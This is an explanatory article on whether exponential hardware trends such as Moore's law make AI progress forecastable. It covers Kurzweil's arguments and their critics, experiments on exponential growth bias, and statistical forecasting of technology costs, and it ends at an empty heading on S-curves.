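# Do exponential hardware trends make gains in AI and digital services forecastable?

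## What is being claimed about hardware and AI progress?

Computer hardware has improved exponentially for decades, meaning by a roughly constant factor per period, such as doubling every two years. Many writers infer that artificial intelligence (AI) and digital services will improve on a similar schedule, and that the result will surprise most people. All versions of this inference depend on the arithmetic of doubling.

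### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, twenty by about a million, and thirty by about a billion. The early gains are small, though. The science review Inference compares a series that starts at 1 and adds 10 at each step with one that starts at 1 and doubles. The adding series is still ahead after five steps, at 51 to 32, but after ten the doubling series leads by 1,024 to 101.

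The doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. Kucharski's *Exponentially counterintuitive* gives a rule of thumb for it, which is to divide 72 by the percentage growth per period. Something that grows 10% a year doubles in about seven years.

Analysts usually plot exponential growth on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. The growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A step of one "order of magnitude" is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings. On an ordinary axis, the same data stay close to the bottom for years and then rise steeply. Ray Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) illustrates the difference with the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s without the general public noticing. A decade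 later it grew from 20 million to 80 million nodes, also in two years, and this time everybody noticed. Both rises are the same height on a logarithmic chart because each is a fourfold increase.

### What Moore forecast

The best-known exponential in computing began as an argument about manufacturing cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, pointed out that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, so each one costs less. Past a certain number, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore wrote that this number had been doubling roughly every year and that he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. At that rate,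 it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

The Computer History Museum's *1965* reports that Moore drew his line through only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015) says the laboratory chips of the day had about 60 components. Starting from 64, the ten doublings give 65,536.

According to the Computer History Museum's biography of Moore, he lengthened the doubling time to two years in 1975. Over twenty years, doubling every two years instead of every year reduces the predicted growth from a factor of about a million to about 1,000.

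Moore's paper also predicted home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable personal communications equipment. He gave dates for the component counts and costs, but neither dates nor a curve for these products.

"Moore's law" has since shifted in meaning from a count of components to computing power per dollar, or price-performance. The shift had a physical basis, since smaller components sit closer together and so run faster. Kurzweil argued that speed per unit of cost was the better measure because it captures improvements in computer design that a transistor count misses. By the turn of the century the looser meaning was common. In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) described the law as computation getting twice as fast for a given cost about every year and a half, while Kurzweil put the doubling time of computing per dollar at one year. Extrapolating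 "Moore's law" over twenty years can therefore give a factor of about 1,000 (transistors doubling every two years), 10,000 (Lanier's version) or a million (Kurzweil's).

### The argument from exponential hardware

Kurzweil developed the general argument in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the 2001 essay, and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argues that people expect progress to continue at its recent pace because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight and the recent past dominates their memories. He calls this the "intuitive linear" view and contrasts it with the "historical exponential view". Forecasters who hold the linear view, he says, expect too much in the short run, because they leave out practical details, and far too little in the long run. He estimated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

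For the exponential itself he offers a mechanism, the "law of accelerating returns". Better tools help to build the next generation of tools, and as a technology becomes more cost-effective it attracts more money. He puts this into a small model. Let *V* be computing power per dollar, *W* the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and *N* the amount spent on computing. Power per dollar is proportional to knowledge (*V* = *c*₁*W*), and knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing that people do (d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*). If spending is constant, *W* grows at a constant percentage rate, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending itself grows exponentially, the growth rate climbs too, and the result is what Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. (His final simplified formula doesn't quite follow: its exponent grows only with the square of time, which is slower than the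 equations imply. The curve he fits to the historical data is the faster kind.)

Kurzweil's data cover 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He concluded that speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He accepted that each particular technology follows an S-curve, growing exponentially and then levelling off at a limit, and he expected Moore's law in the narrow sense to end by 2019. But he counted integrated circuits as the fifth technology in a sequence that began with electromechanical calculators, and he expected a sixth, probably three-dimensional circuitry, to take over. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), Lanier asked whether such trends were real or came from choosing points that fit. Kurzweil replied in *One Half of an Argument* (2001) that the pattern gets clearer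 as he adds machines. That is a fair answer for computing per dollar, where the gains are enormous and anyone can add a machine to the chart. It is a weaker answer for the claim that all technological progress accelerates, because such progress has no agreed unit.

From there, Kurzweil has forecast AI that can do anything a human can by 2029 and, by 2045, the "Singularity", his word for change so fast that it breaks with all earlier history. The critical account in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) takes his law as a claim that this outcome is inevitable. Moore said in 2008 that a technological singularity was unlikely ever to occur, according to Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a student project.

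Kurzweil still makes the argument in much the same form. In an interview in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), he says computation per dollar has grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939, which is about 56 doublings, or one every eighteen months on average. The latest chip he cites delivers half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, or 5 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. His 2001 model predicted 2 × 10¹⁶ for the same money by around 2023, forty times as much, although it assumed a cheaper kind of calculation.

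Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, made a related complaint in a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He uses different evidence, extrapolating measurements of AI systems themselves. His main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. This kind of argument doesn't have to infer abilities from chips, but it does assume that the measured trend will continue, and growth in computing has helped drive that trend.

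The hardware version has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People project the future as a straight line from the recent past.
2. Computer hardware keeps improving exponentially.
3. More hardware yields matching gains in what computers do.
4. So people underestimate what computers will soon do.

Psychologists have run laboratory tests of the claim that people project trends as straight lines, and engineers can check the claim about hardware against decades of price lists. The weak point is the claim that AI makes matching gains. Suppose that a system's score on some test rises by a fixed number of points each time the computing behind it grows tenfold. If computing grows exponentially, the score will rise by the same number of points every year, so a straight-line forecast of the score will be right where an exponential one would be wrong. Whether linear intuition misleads people about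 AI therefore depends on how ability changes with computing, which hardware trends alone don't show.

### Does software keep up?

Lanier challenged the link between hardware and ability. He accepted that hardware was improving exponentially and found the implications dizzying, but he thought the core techniques for writing software had not kept pace. He half-seriously proposed a reverse Moore's law, under which programs get slower and more bloated as processors get faster.

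Lanier's best example is a search program on his laptop. Around 1990 it took about an hour to index his files. In 2000, on a machine that was faster in every respect, it had to run overnight. Part of the reason is that for many problems, the work grows faster than the amount of data. If the work grows with the square of the data, doubling both the data and the speed of the machine doubles the waiting time. Another part is that his disk's capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connection used to read it. The rest is what Lanier calls brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", and the bigger a program gets, the more effort its programmers spend on old code and on pieces that don't quite fit together. He saw no evidence that Moore's law was fast enough to overcome these problems without new intellectual achievements that nobody could foresee.

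Kurzweil replied that Lanier had forgotten how bad old computers were. He argued that programs respond slowly because users keep demanding more of them, and that anyone content with the features of fifteen years earlier could have them instantly. His counterexample was speech recognition. In 1985, a $5,000 program had a 1,000-word vocabulary, needed three hours of training and could not handle continuous speech. In 2001, a $50 program had a 100,000-word vocabulary, needed five minutes of training and could handle continuous speech.

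These gains are large enough to rebut the claim that software stands still, but the premise requires them to match the gains in hardware, and they fall well short. Kurzweil rightly called both trends exponential, but he estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, while processor price-performance doubled every year. At those rates, over 24 years, programmers' productivity would grow by a factor of 16 and processor price-performance by a factor of about 17 million.

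Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made a deeper version of the objection in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought scientists were unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045 because of what they called the "complexity brake". The deeper scientists go into a natural system, they say in a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Kurzweil's timetable would therefore require a "massive acceleration" of brain science, in the words of an extract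 in *Existential risk from AI*.

Kurzweil's model produces exponential growth because it assumes that discoveries do not get harder. In the model, a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know. If each advance instead took effort in proportion to the knowledge already accumulated, and spending stayed constant, the same feedback loop would produce linear growth.

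In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complains that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments of the 2005 book, which he says already dealt with such criticisms. His main answer is in the earlier exchange with Lanier, where he grants that enough hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. He argues that the brain can supply the missing software. Its initial design must be fairly compact, he says, because the genome contains about 23 million bytes of useful information, and most of the brain's complexity arises as it organises itself in response to the world. He suggests that engineers could likewise use neural networks and other learning methods, avoiding much of the brittleness of hand-written code. He expected detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years.

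Later events have contradicted parts of both positions. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text. Their developers did not first work out how human cognition operates, so the complexity brake on neuroscience did not stop them. They also did not need the brain scans that Kurzweil had mainly counted on, though he was right about learning systems. The success of these models also changes Lanier's objection, because a developer can give a learning system more computing without writing proportionately more code. Researchers can measure how much the extra computing improves the system's abilities, but neither Kurzweil nor Lanier had done so.

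### Five quantities that people run together

Much of the confusion comes from switching between quantities that have different units. There are at least five such quantities, and a forecast of one does not by itself provide a forecast of the next.

| Quantity | Typical unit | What a forecaster needs besides the quantity above it |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | Calculations per second per dollar | (starting point) |
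| Total compute used | FLOP, meaning single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers | Spending, and how long the machines run |
| Benchmark score | Percentage of a fixed set of test tasks solved | Methods, data, and the difficulty of the tasks |
| Price and quality of a service | Dollars per completed task, at a stated error rate | Other costs, and reliability in ordinary use |
| Economic output | Inflation-adjusted dollars per year | How widely people use the service, and how much of the economy it touches |

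Kurzweil's model calculates total compute by multiplying computation per dollar by spending, and the two need not grow at the same rate. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years while spending doubles every year, total compute grows eightfold in two years. Only one of those three doublings comes from better hardware, and the other two come from larger budgets, which can stop growing suddenly.

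A benchmark score expressed as a percentage can't grow exponentially for long because it can't exceed 100%. A system that solves 80% of a test cannot double its score, however much computing power it has. A time horizon has no such upper limit, which makes it easier to plot on a logarithmic chart, but it still describes performance on a chosen set of tasks.

Turning an AI system that scores well on tests into a service also requires staff, premises, checking and the correction of mistakes, and better chips do not lower those costs. If computing makes up a tenth of a service's total cost, a thousandfold fall in the price of computing lowers that total by just under 10%.

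Economic output has grown much more slowly than computation per dollar. In the 2025 interview, Kurzweil showed a chart of American income per person rising tenfold in constant dollars over a hundred years, and he attributed the rise to computation. That is 3.3 doublings, or about one every thirty years, while computation per dollar has doubled 56 times since 1939. The income chart also begins well before the first working computer on his other chart, so computation cannot explain all of the rise. An Econlib (2005) post applied his forecasts to the economy and concluded that, if he was right, the debts Americans feared they were accumulating would seem tiny by 2040. It also raised the question of how anyone would know the economy was on that path until it was nearly there.

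## Do people underestimate exponential growth?

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied exponential growth bias, the habit of projecting exponential trends as straight lines. The economists Stango and Zinman (2009) defined it as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively", a definition repeated in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a review of the evidence. The experiments mostly test intuition rather than calculation, since they usually forbid calculators and some allow only twenty or thirty seconds per answer.

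### The 1975 experiment and its critics

The modern research began with Wagenaar and Sagaria's *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975). They showed people five yearly values of a pollution index, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for the value in the tenth year. Each number is about 2.72 times the one before, so at that rate the index would reach about 22,000. Ninety percent of the subjects gave an answer less than half that.

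Wagenaar and Sagaria summarised the answers in a formula. If the true series grows by a factor of *e*ᵇ each year, people extend it as if the factor were α*e*^(βb). Here β is the fraction of the exponent that a person takes into account, and α is a general willingness to name large numbers, whatever the growth rate. A person for whom both equal 1 makes no error. Timmers and Wagenaar reported in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) that β had been about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and about 0.04 for most who saw graphs. With α at 1, a person with a β of 0.20 treats yearly growth of 172% as if it were 22%, and forecasts about 400 for the tenth year instead of 22,000. A person with a β of 0.04 forecasts about 180.

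This error differs slightly from the one Kurzweil describes. Someone who follows the formula expects growth by a constant factor but chooses far too small a factor. Jones (1984) disagreed in *Perception of inflation*, arguing that people extend a polynomial, a curve built from powers such as squares and cubes. The simplest such curve is a straight line. Keren (1984) replied in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model* that several studies had documented the underestimation well, and that only the mental computation behind it was unclear.

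Researchers cite the 1975 study more and more often, but Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls it "seriously flawed" and urges them to evaluate such work before repeating its errors. He also takes the case as a reminder of how readily even experienced researchers underestimate exponential dynamics.

Apart from Hamann's case, the task has a weakness because five numbers don't determine a curve. The simplest polynomial that passes exactly through 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 reaches about 4,350 in the tenth year, a fifth of the exponential answer. A subject who continued that curve perfectly would still count among the 90%. So the 90% may include people who had a different curve in mind, as well as people who misjudged the growth.

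In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers tested whether people extrapolate exponential growth by fitting polynomials. They gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same stretch of curve. The simplest polynomial through seven points climbs much faster than the one through three, so people who fit polynomials should give higher answers when they see more data. The students gave lower answers, and when the points covered five years, answers based on three points were about three times as high as those based on seven. Wagenaar and Timmers thought that people judge growth from the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which shrink when the points are closer together. Seeing fewer points raised the students' answers but did not make them more sensitive to the growth rate.

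That result is evidence against Jones, but it does little to address Hamann's criticism, because one of the original researchers obtained it using a close variant of the original task. Better evidence comes from other researchers who used different methods.

### What happens when people know the growth rate

One way to remove the ambiguity is to tell people how fast the quantity grows. Schonger and Sele (2021) did this in *Intuition and exponential growth*. In March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, they tested 227 students, nearly all at Swiss universities and none studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The students estimated, without a calculator, how many cases of a disease a country with 974 cases would have after thirty days. One group read the daily growth rate and the other read the equivalent doubling time. Both groups also estimated how many infections the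 country would avoid by slowing the spread from a faster rate to a slower one.

| What the students read | Correct answer | Median answer | Share answering too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubles every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| Grows 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| Growth slows from 26% to 9% a day (cases avoided) | 986,330 | 8,600 | 94% |
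| Doubling time lengthens from 3 to 8 days (cases avoided) | 984,271 | 82,000 | 87% |

If 974 cases double every three days, they double ten times in thirty days and reach nearly a million. The median answer from students who knew the doubling time was equivalent to about eight doublings. The median from students who knew only the daily growth rate of 26% was 15,000, or about four doublings. That is fairly close to linear growth, since adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day gives about 8,600 after a month. Kurzweil's "intuitive linear view" describes this second group's answers reasonably well.

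At the slower rate, though, the bias almost disappeared among people who knew the doubling time, and their median answer was slightly too high. So the size of the error depends on the amount of growth and how it is described. Engineers nearly always state Moore's law as a doubling time, which is the easier form.

The last two rows of the table show that the students badly underestimated how much difference a change in the growth rate makes. The difference they gave was often smaller than the one implied by their own answers to the other two questions. Someone with the same intuition would underestimate the effect of Moore's change from a one-year to a two-year doubling time. Exponential growth bias can therefore make people underestimate the losses from a slowdown as well as the benefits of continued growth.

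For forecasts that cover decades, it also matters whether the error compounds. Schonger and Sele describe a model by Levy and Tasoff in which people's expectations are a weighted mix of exponential and linear growth. A person who weights the two equally is wrong by a factor of about two, whether after ten doublings or twenty. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula, a person with a β of 0.20 and an α of 1 would be wrong by a factor of 256 after ten doublings and 65,536 after twenty. Neither model fits the Swiss medians closely, but the error was larger when growth was faster. Among students who saw growth rates, the median answer was 39% of the true value at the slow rate and 1.5% at the fast one.

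Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. When Schonger and Sele asked the students how others had done on the faster question, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group said that most had answered too low. Most of these students had answered too low themselves. A writer who says the public doesn't understand exponentials may well be right, but that opinion doesn't show that the writer estimates them any better.

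People underestimate exponential growth less when they get simple help. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online studies with Americans in the same month. In one, everyone was told that cases were doubling every three days and then estimated the total fifteen days ahead. People who first estimated four intermediate totals, three days apart, gave final figures 173% higher than people who estimated only the final total. In another, people who were given the doubling time and a three-sentence warning that many people forget how the spread speeds up estimated recent growth more accurately, though their estimates were still too flat.

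In their first study, participants guessed the American case count for each of the previous five days and underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7%. That figure measures the error in growth, not in the number of cases. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their guesses formed a nearly straight line that was not steep enough. This is good evidence that people picture recent exponential growth as flatter than it was. Part of the flatness may come from simply not knowing the counts, since a person who vaguely remembers one recent total will tend to guess similar numbers for the days around it.

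### Falling numbers and logarithmic charts

Any exponential rise can also be described as an exponential fall. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, the price of a calculation halves every two years. Timmers and Wagenaar suspected that people would handle the falling version better, because most of the change happens in the part they can see. They showed 21 falling series to 35 students at Utrecht, who had half a minute to extrapolate each one. For the series 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, for example, the right answer five years later is 3.

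The best quarter of the students who made such predictions gave essentially correct answers. The median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, about three times the usual figure for rising numbers. Other students had to say when a series would reach a given level. The right answer was always 1980. Even at the third quartile, towards the weaker end of that group, the typical answers were 1980 for one set of series and 1982 for the other two.

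These results also rule out the simplest version of the straight-line theory. A straight line through the last two values of that series, 1,097 and 403, falls below zero a year later. People who extended the line that way would overstate the decline, but the students tended to understate it. In a second experiment, 27 students compared rising and falling curves on paper. Falling curves again looked faster, although the difference was smaller than with numbers.

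Logarithmic charts should also help, because they turn exponential growth into a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend linear and exponential trends on scatterplots, by pointing or naming a number. The plots had linear or logarithmic axes and varying amounts of noise. Participants extended linear trends precisely and with little bias, but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy. They underestimated it less when the axis was logarithmic, when the data had no noise, or when they knew more mathematics. Real technology data are noisy, so this underestimation is relevant to anyone who views them on a linear axis.

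Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found a more limited benefit from logarithmic axes. They showed 122 volunteers the first twenty days of imaginary epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day thirty. With a logarithmic axis, estimates were close to correct when growth averaged 31% a day, and better than with a linear axis when it averaged 34%. Between 36% and 38%, estimates were clearly worst with a linear axis that ran up to 10,000, which left the early cases near the bottom of the chart. In most of these comparisons, estimates were about as good with a linear axis fitted to the data as with a logarithmic one.

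This is not clear evidence in favour of logarithmic charts. Hutzler and colleagues made growth slow down a little every day, to imitate Covid-19, so the lines on their logarithmic charts bent downwards. Anyone who extended the latest stretch in a straight line would have guessed too high. People who estimated accurately at the lowest growth rate may therefore have judged the bend well, or they may have guessed low out of habit, which happened to suit a slowing epidemic.

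Logarithmic axes also cause mistakes. According to the editorial *Highlights in psychology*, Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found that people made more errors when describing a graph with a logarithmic scale, but that a linear scale misled them when they made predictions. A short lesson reduced both problems.

### Compound interest

Household finance offers the clearest real-world case because a contract can fix the interest rate, which determines the shape of the curve. In the first experiment in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), a majority of participants expected retirement savings to grow linearly over forty years, and so grossly underestimated the final balance. According to the summary in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019), Stango and Zinman found that people with more of this bias borrow more, save less and prefer shorter maturities.

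The direction of this association makes sense, because someone who underestimates compounding will think that debt costs less and savings earn less than they do. But the association can't show that the bias causes the borrowing, since people who are bad at compound interest may differ from others in many other ways.

Cordes and colleagues studied how much of the error comes from the difficulty of mental arithmetic. They paid students for accuracy on fourteen financial questions and asked each question twice, first without a calculator and then with one. Errors the students still made with the calculator were conceptual, because they came from not knowing what to calculate. The students were strongly overconfident about their unaided answers. On average they were also willing to pay more for the calculator than it was worth to them, and the amount they offered hardly depended on how much it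 helped with a given question.

### From the laboratory to technology

The experimenters didn't ask participants to forecast a technology, and they told them to assume that the growth would continue. Timmers and Wagenaar asked what would happen "if nothing will stop" the trend. Wagenaar and Timmers asked for the later value "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". A forecaster looking at computers must judge whether the growth will last, which is the hardest part of forecasting a technology.

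That judgement can greatly change the right answer. For example, an S-curve could start at the same pace as the 1975 pollution index but have a ceiling of 5,000. Its first five values would be 3, 7, 20, 54 and 144, almost the same as the exponential series, and any noise in the data would hide the difference. In the tenth year, the S-curve would be at about 4,100 and the exponential at 22,000. Schonger and Sele note in a footnote that most or all processes that people call exponential face some limit, so an S-curve may be the better model over the long run.

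Forecasting researchers call the habit of expecting a trend to flatten "trend damping". The habit is reasonable in everyday life, because epidemics run out of people to infect and new products run out of customers. But it looks like bias in the laboratory, because experimenters score every answer against a curve that never flattens.

But damping doesn't explain every low forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks the index is equally likely to follow the exponential or the S-curve with its ceiling at 5,000. The average of the two outcomes is about 13,000, which is well below 22,000 but far above 400, an answer that would be right only if growth stopped after one more year. Damping also doesn't explain why people given a fixed growth rate were off by a factor of more than sixty, or why Americans saw a rise in coronavirus cases that had already happened as flatter than it was. The bias is real,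 but a low forecast alone is poor evidence of it.

To find this underestimation in technology forecasts, a researcher would have to separate beliefs about how long the doubling will continue from beliefs about how large the quantity will be by then. Someone who expects computing per dollar to double every two years for another twenty years, but to end up only fifty times higher, has made the mistake that psychologists describe, since ten doublings give a 1,024-fold increase. A forecast of a thirtyfold increase involves no arithmetic mistake if the forecaster expects the doubling to stop after ten years. It depends on a view about physics and manufacturing, which may be right or wrong for reasons unrelated to intuition. Similarly, an expert whose forecast for an AI benchmark proves too low may simply have expected less from new methods.

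It also matters who is forecasting. Moore projected ten doublings without trouble because he calculated them. Computing specialists have doubling times, logarithmic charts and spreadsheets, which reduce the bias in experiments, and they have years to get used to the numbers. Lammers and colleagues mention an earlier finding that experience of hyperinflation in Israel in the early 1980s made people more receptive to information that corrects the bias, so familiarity may help too. But these aids don't show when a trend will end. On a logarithmic chart, a trend that will last another thirty years looks the same as one that will break next year, and people who have learned to distrust linear intuition may be too willing to extend the line.

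The general public is more prone to this error, but perhaps makes it less often than Kurzweil assumes. Most people never see a series of hardware prices, so they never extrapolate one. In his example of the early internet, few outsiders knew how fast the network was growing, so most had no trend to misjudge. Not knowing about the growth could explain their later surprise, even if people are not especially bad at judging exponentials.

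## How predictable is computer hardware itself?

A straight line on a logarithmic chart can't show when a trend will end, but the histories of many technologies can show how large the errors usually are when such lines are used to forecast. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer, and tested how well simple extrapolation would have forecast them. It worked in that a forecaster could have calculated the typical size of the errors beforehand, but for computer hardware those errors are large.

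### Moore's law as a random walk

Analysts often forecast an exponential trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of past prices. This assumes that the price returns to the line after any disturbance. If a shortage pushes a component's price 30% above the trend this year, the forecast for next year is still on the line.

Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead. Every year the logarithm of the price changes by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the next change starts from wherever the price has got to:

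log price next year = log price this year + μ + shock

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, which is negative when a technology is getting cheaper, and *K* is the volatility, or typical size of the shocks. The forecast extends the latest price at the average rate of the last *m* yearly changes.

The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and over τ years their sum has a variance (the square of the typical error) of *K*²τ. The estimated drift is also slightly off, because an average of *m* noisy changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*. An error in the yearly rate grows in proportion to the number of years, so it adds *K*²τ²/*m*. Together:

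variance of the forecast error = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

Error in the estimated drift contributes more variance than new shocks once the forecast extends further ahead than the data extend back. In a twenty-year forecast based on five yearly changes, new shocks contribute 20 units of variance and error in the estimated drift contributes 80.

The transistor price series contains 37 yearly changes. Its drift is −0.50 in natural logarithms, so the price falls by about 39% a year and halves every 17 months. Its volatility is 0.24. Over ten years the logarithm should fall by 5, so the median forecast is a price 148 times lower. The typical error in the logarithm is 0.24 × √(10 + 100/37), or 0.86. The 95% range extends about two typical errors either way, from a 26-fold fall to an 840-fold one.

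Even that range is too narrow, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond add a parameter for how strongly each shock carries over into the next year, and set it to the value that best matches the errors they observed. This widens the ten-year range for the fall in transistor prices to roughly 14- to 1,500-fold, which means the price halves anywhere from about every two and a half years to every eleven months. Over twenty years, a forecaster can be confident of a large fall but not of its size, since the median is about 22,000-fold and the range runs from roughly 560-fold to 870,000-fold.

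### How well the forecasts worked

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts that use only the data available at some past date. They took six years of prices for a technology, forecast each later year up to twenty years ahead, then moved on a year and repeated the process. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual prices. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, provided that shocks carry over from one year to the next. If each year's shock were independent, the squared errors should have been only about half as large.

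Forecasts up to eleven years ahead had no detectable tendency to overestimate or underestimate progress. Over longer periods, progress was slightly slower than forecast, although far fewer technologies have records long enough to test this.

Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is. They started with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. They judged this on each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. The hindcasts include some sharp changes of trend among the other 53, but those technologies all got cheaper over their full records, so the results are little guide to how often a technology with a promising trend ends up no cheaper.

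Technologies that improve faster also tend to improve less predictably. American milk production improved by about 2% a year with a volatility of 0.02, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell by 57% a year with a volatility of 0.83. A line fitted across all 53 technologies implies a volatility of about 0.40 for something that improves as fast as the transistor. The transistor's actual volatility is 0.24, so Moore's law is unusually steady for its speed and a poor guide to how reliable other fast trends will be.

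Performance per dollar has grown less steadily for AI chips. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that from 2023 to 2025 the performance bought by the average dollar spent on them grew 49% a year overall, after inflation. Until mid-2024 it grew only 6% a year. Then buyers moved to a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier, and performance per dollar began roughly doubling each year. Over ten years, growth of 6% a year would give less than a twofold gain, while doubling each year would give about a thousandfold gain. This is the τ²/*m* problem in practice, since a forecaster with only a year or two of data can't tell whether the current rate will last.

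The average rate of 49% a year gives a 54-fold gain over ten years. In an analysis of training times, Epoch AI used a lower estimate of 35% a year, which gives a 20-fold gain. Both are well below the transistor's median of 148-fold but inside the wider range. The comparison is rough because Epoch takes each chip's peak performance from its specifications, and chips often run real programs more slowly.

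### Does making more chips make them cheaper?

Moore's law ties progress to time. Its main rival is Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 study of aeroplane manufacturing. Under Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. The proposed explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested Moore's law and Wright's law by hindcasting the prices of 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though the tests gave it an advantage by assuming that the forecaster knew future production. When one law forecast too low a price, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

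Wright's law and Moore's law give nearly the same forecast whenever production grows exponentially. Cumulative transistor production, for example, grew by about 79% a year, and price fell by 44% with each doubling. Together, these rates imply that the natural log of price fell by 0.49 a year, almost exactly the 0.50 given by Moore's law. Cumulative production also grows at a much steadier rate than yearly production, because one bad year hardly changes the total.

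Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production stops growing. Suppose that transistor makers had held their yearly output constant for ten years, so that cumulative production rose about ninefold. Moore's law predicts that the price would still have fallen about 148-fold, while Wright's law predicts a fall of only about sixfold. The historical data contain few such episodes, so they can't settle which forecast is right. Lafond and colleagues point out that the correlation between production and cost is well established but its cause is not. Falling prices lead people to buy more, so they may cause some of the growth in production. Lafond and colleagues also cite research on technologies that kept getting cheaper at an exponential rate even though experience did not accumulate exponentially.

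This disagreement has practical consequences for AI chips because demand from AI companies has raised production enormously. If Wright's law describes a real cause, the spending boom caused some of the recent improvement in chips.

### Physical limits and rising research effort

Statistical models of this kind leave out the physics of shrinking transistors, which was very favourable for about three decades. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described the effects of reducing a transistor's voltage and all its dimensions by the same factor. After a 30% reduction, the transistor takes up half the area, switches about 1.4 times as fast and uses half the power. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors without giving off more heat.

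This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s. Transistors need a certain voltage to switch reliably, and lowering that threshold makes them leak current even when they are off, so voltages stopped falling in proportion to transistor size. At a constant voltage, the same 30% shrink and the same gain in speed would double the heat from each square millimetre. Designers stopped raising clock speeds, which have stayed at a few gigahertz since, and put more processors on each chip instead.

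Extrapolating clock speeds from 2000 would have produced a badly wrong forecast, while extrapolating transistor counts would have worked much better. The break in the clock-speed trend also meant that programs no longer ran faster on new chips automatically. Adding processors can't make a program more than ten times faster if a tenth of its work has to happen in sequence. Neural networks largely avoided this limit because most of their work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which many processors can do at once.

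Keeping the transistor trend going has also taken more and more people. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared the growth in transistor density with research effort, which they estimated by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Density doubled about every two years throughout, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by almost 7% a year, so it halved about every ten years.

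This is direct evidence against the assumption in Kurzweil's model that discoveries don't get harder. Output grew exponentially because research input did too, and a workforce of constant size would have delivered ever slower growth. The trend therefore depended on money as well as ingenuity. This doesn't show that Moore's law was about to end, since the industry could keep hiring researchers as long as its sales grew.

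### Are hardware trends S-curves?

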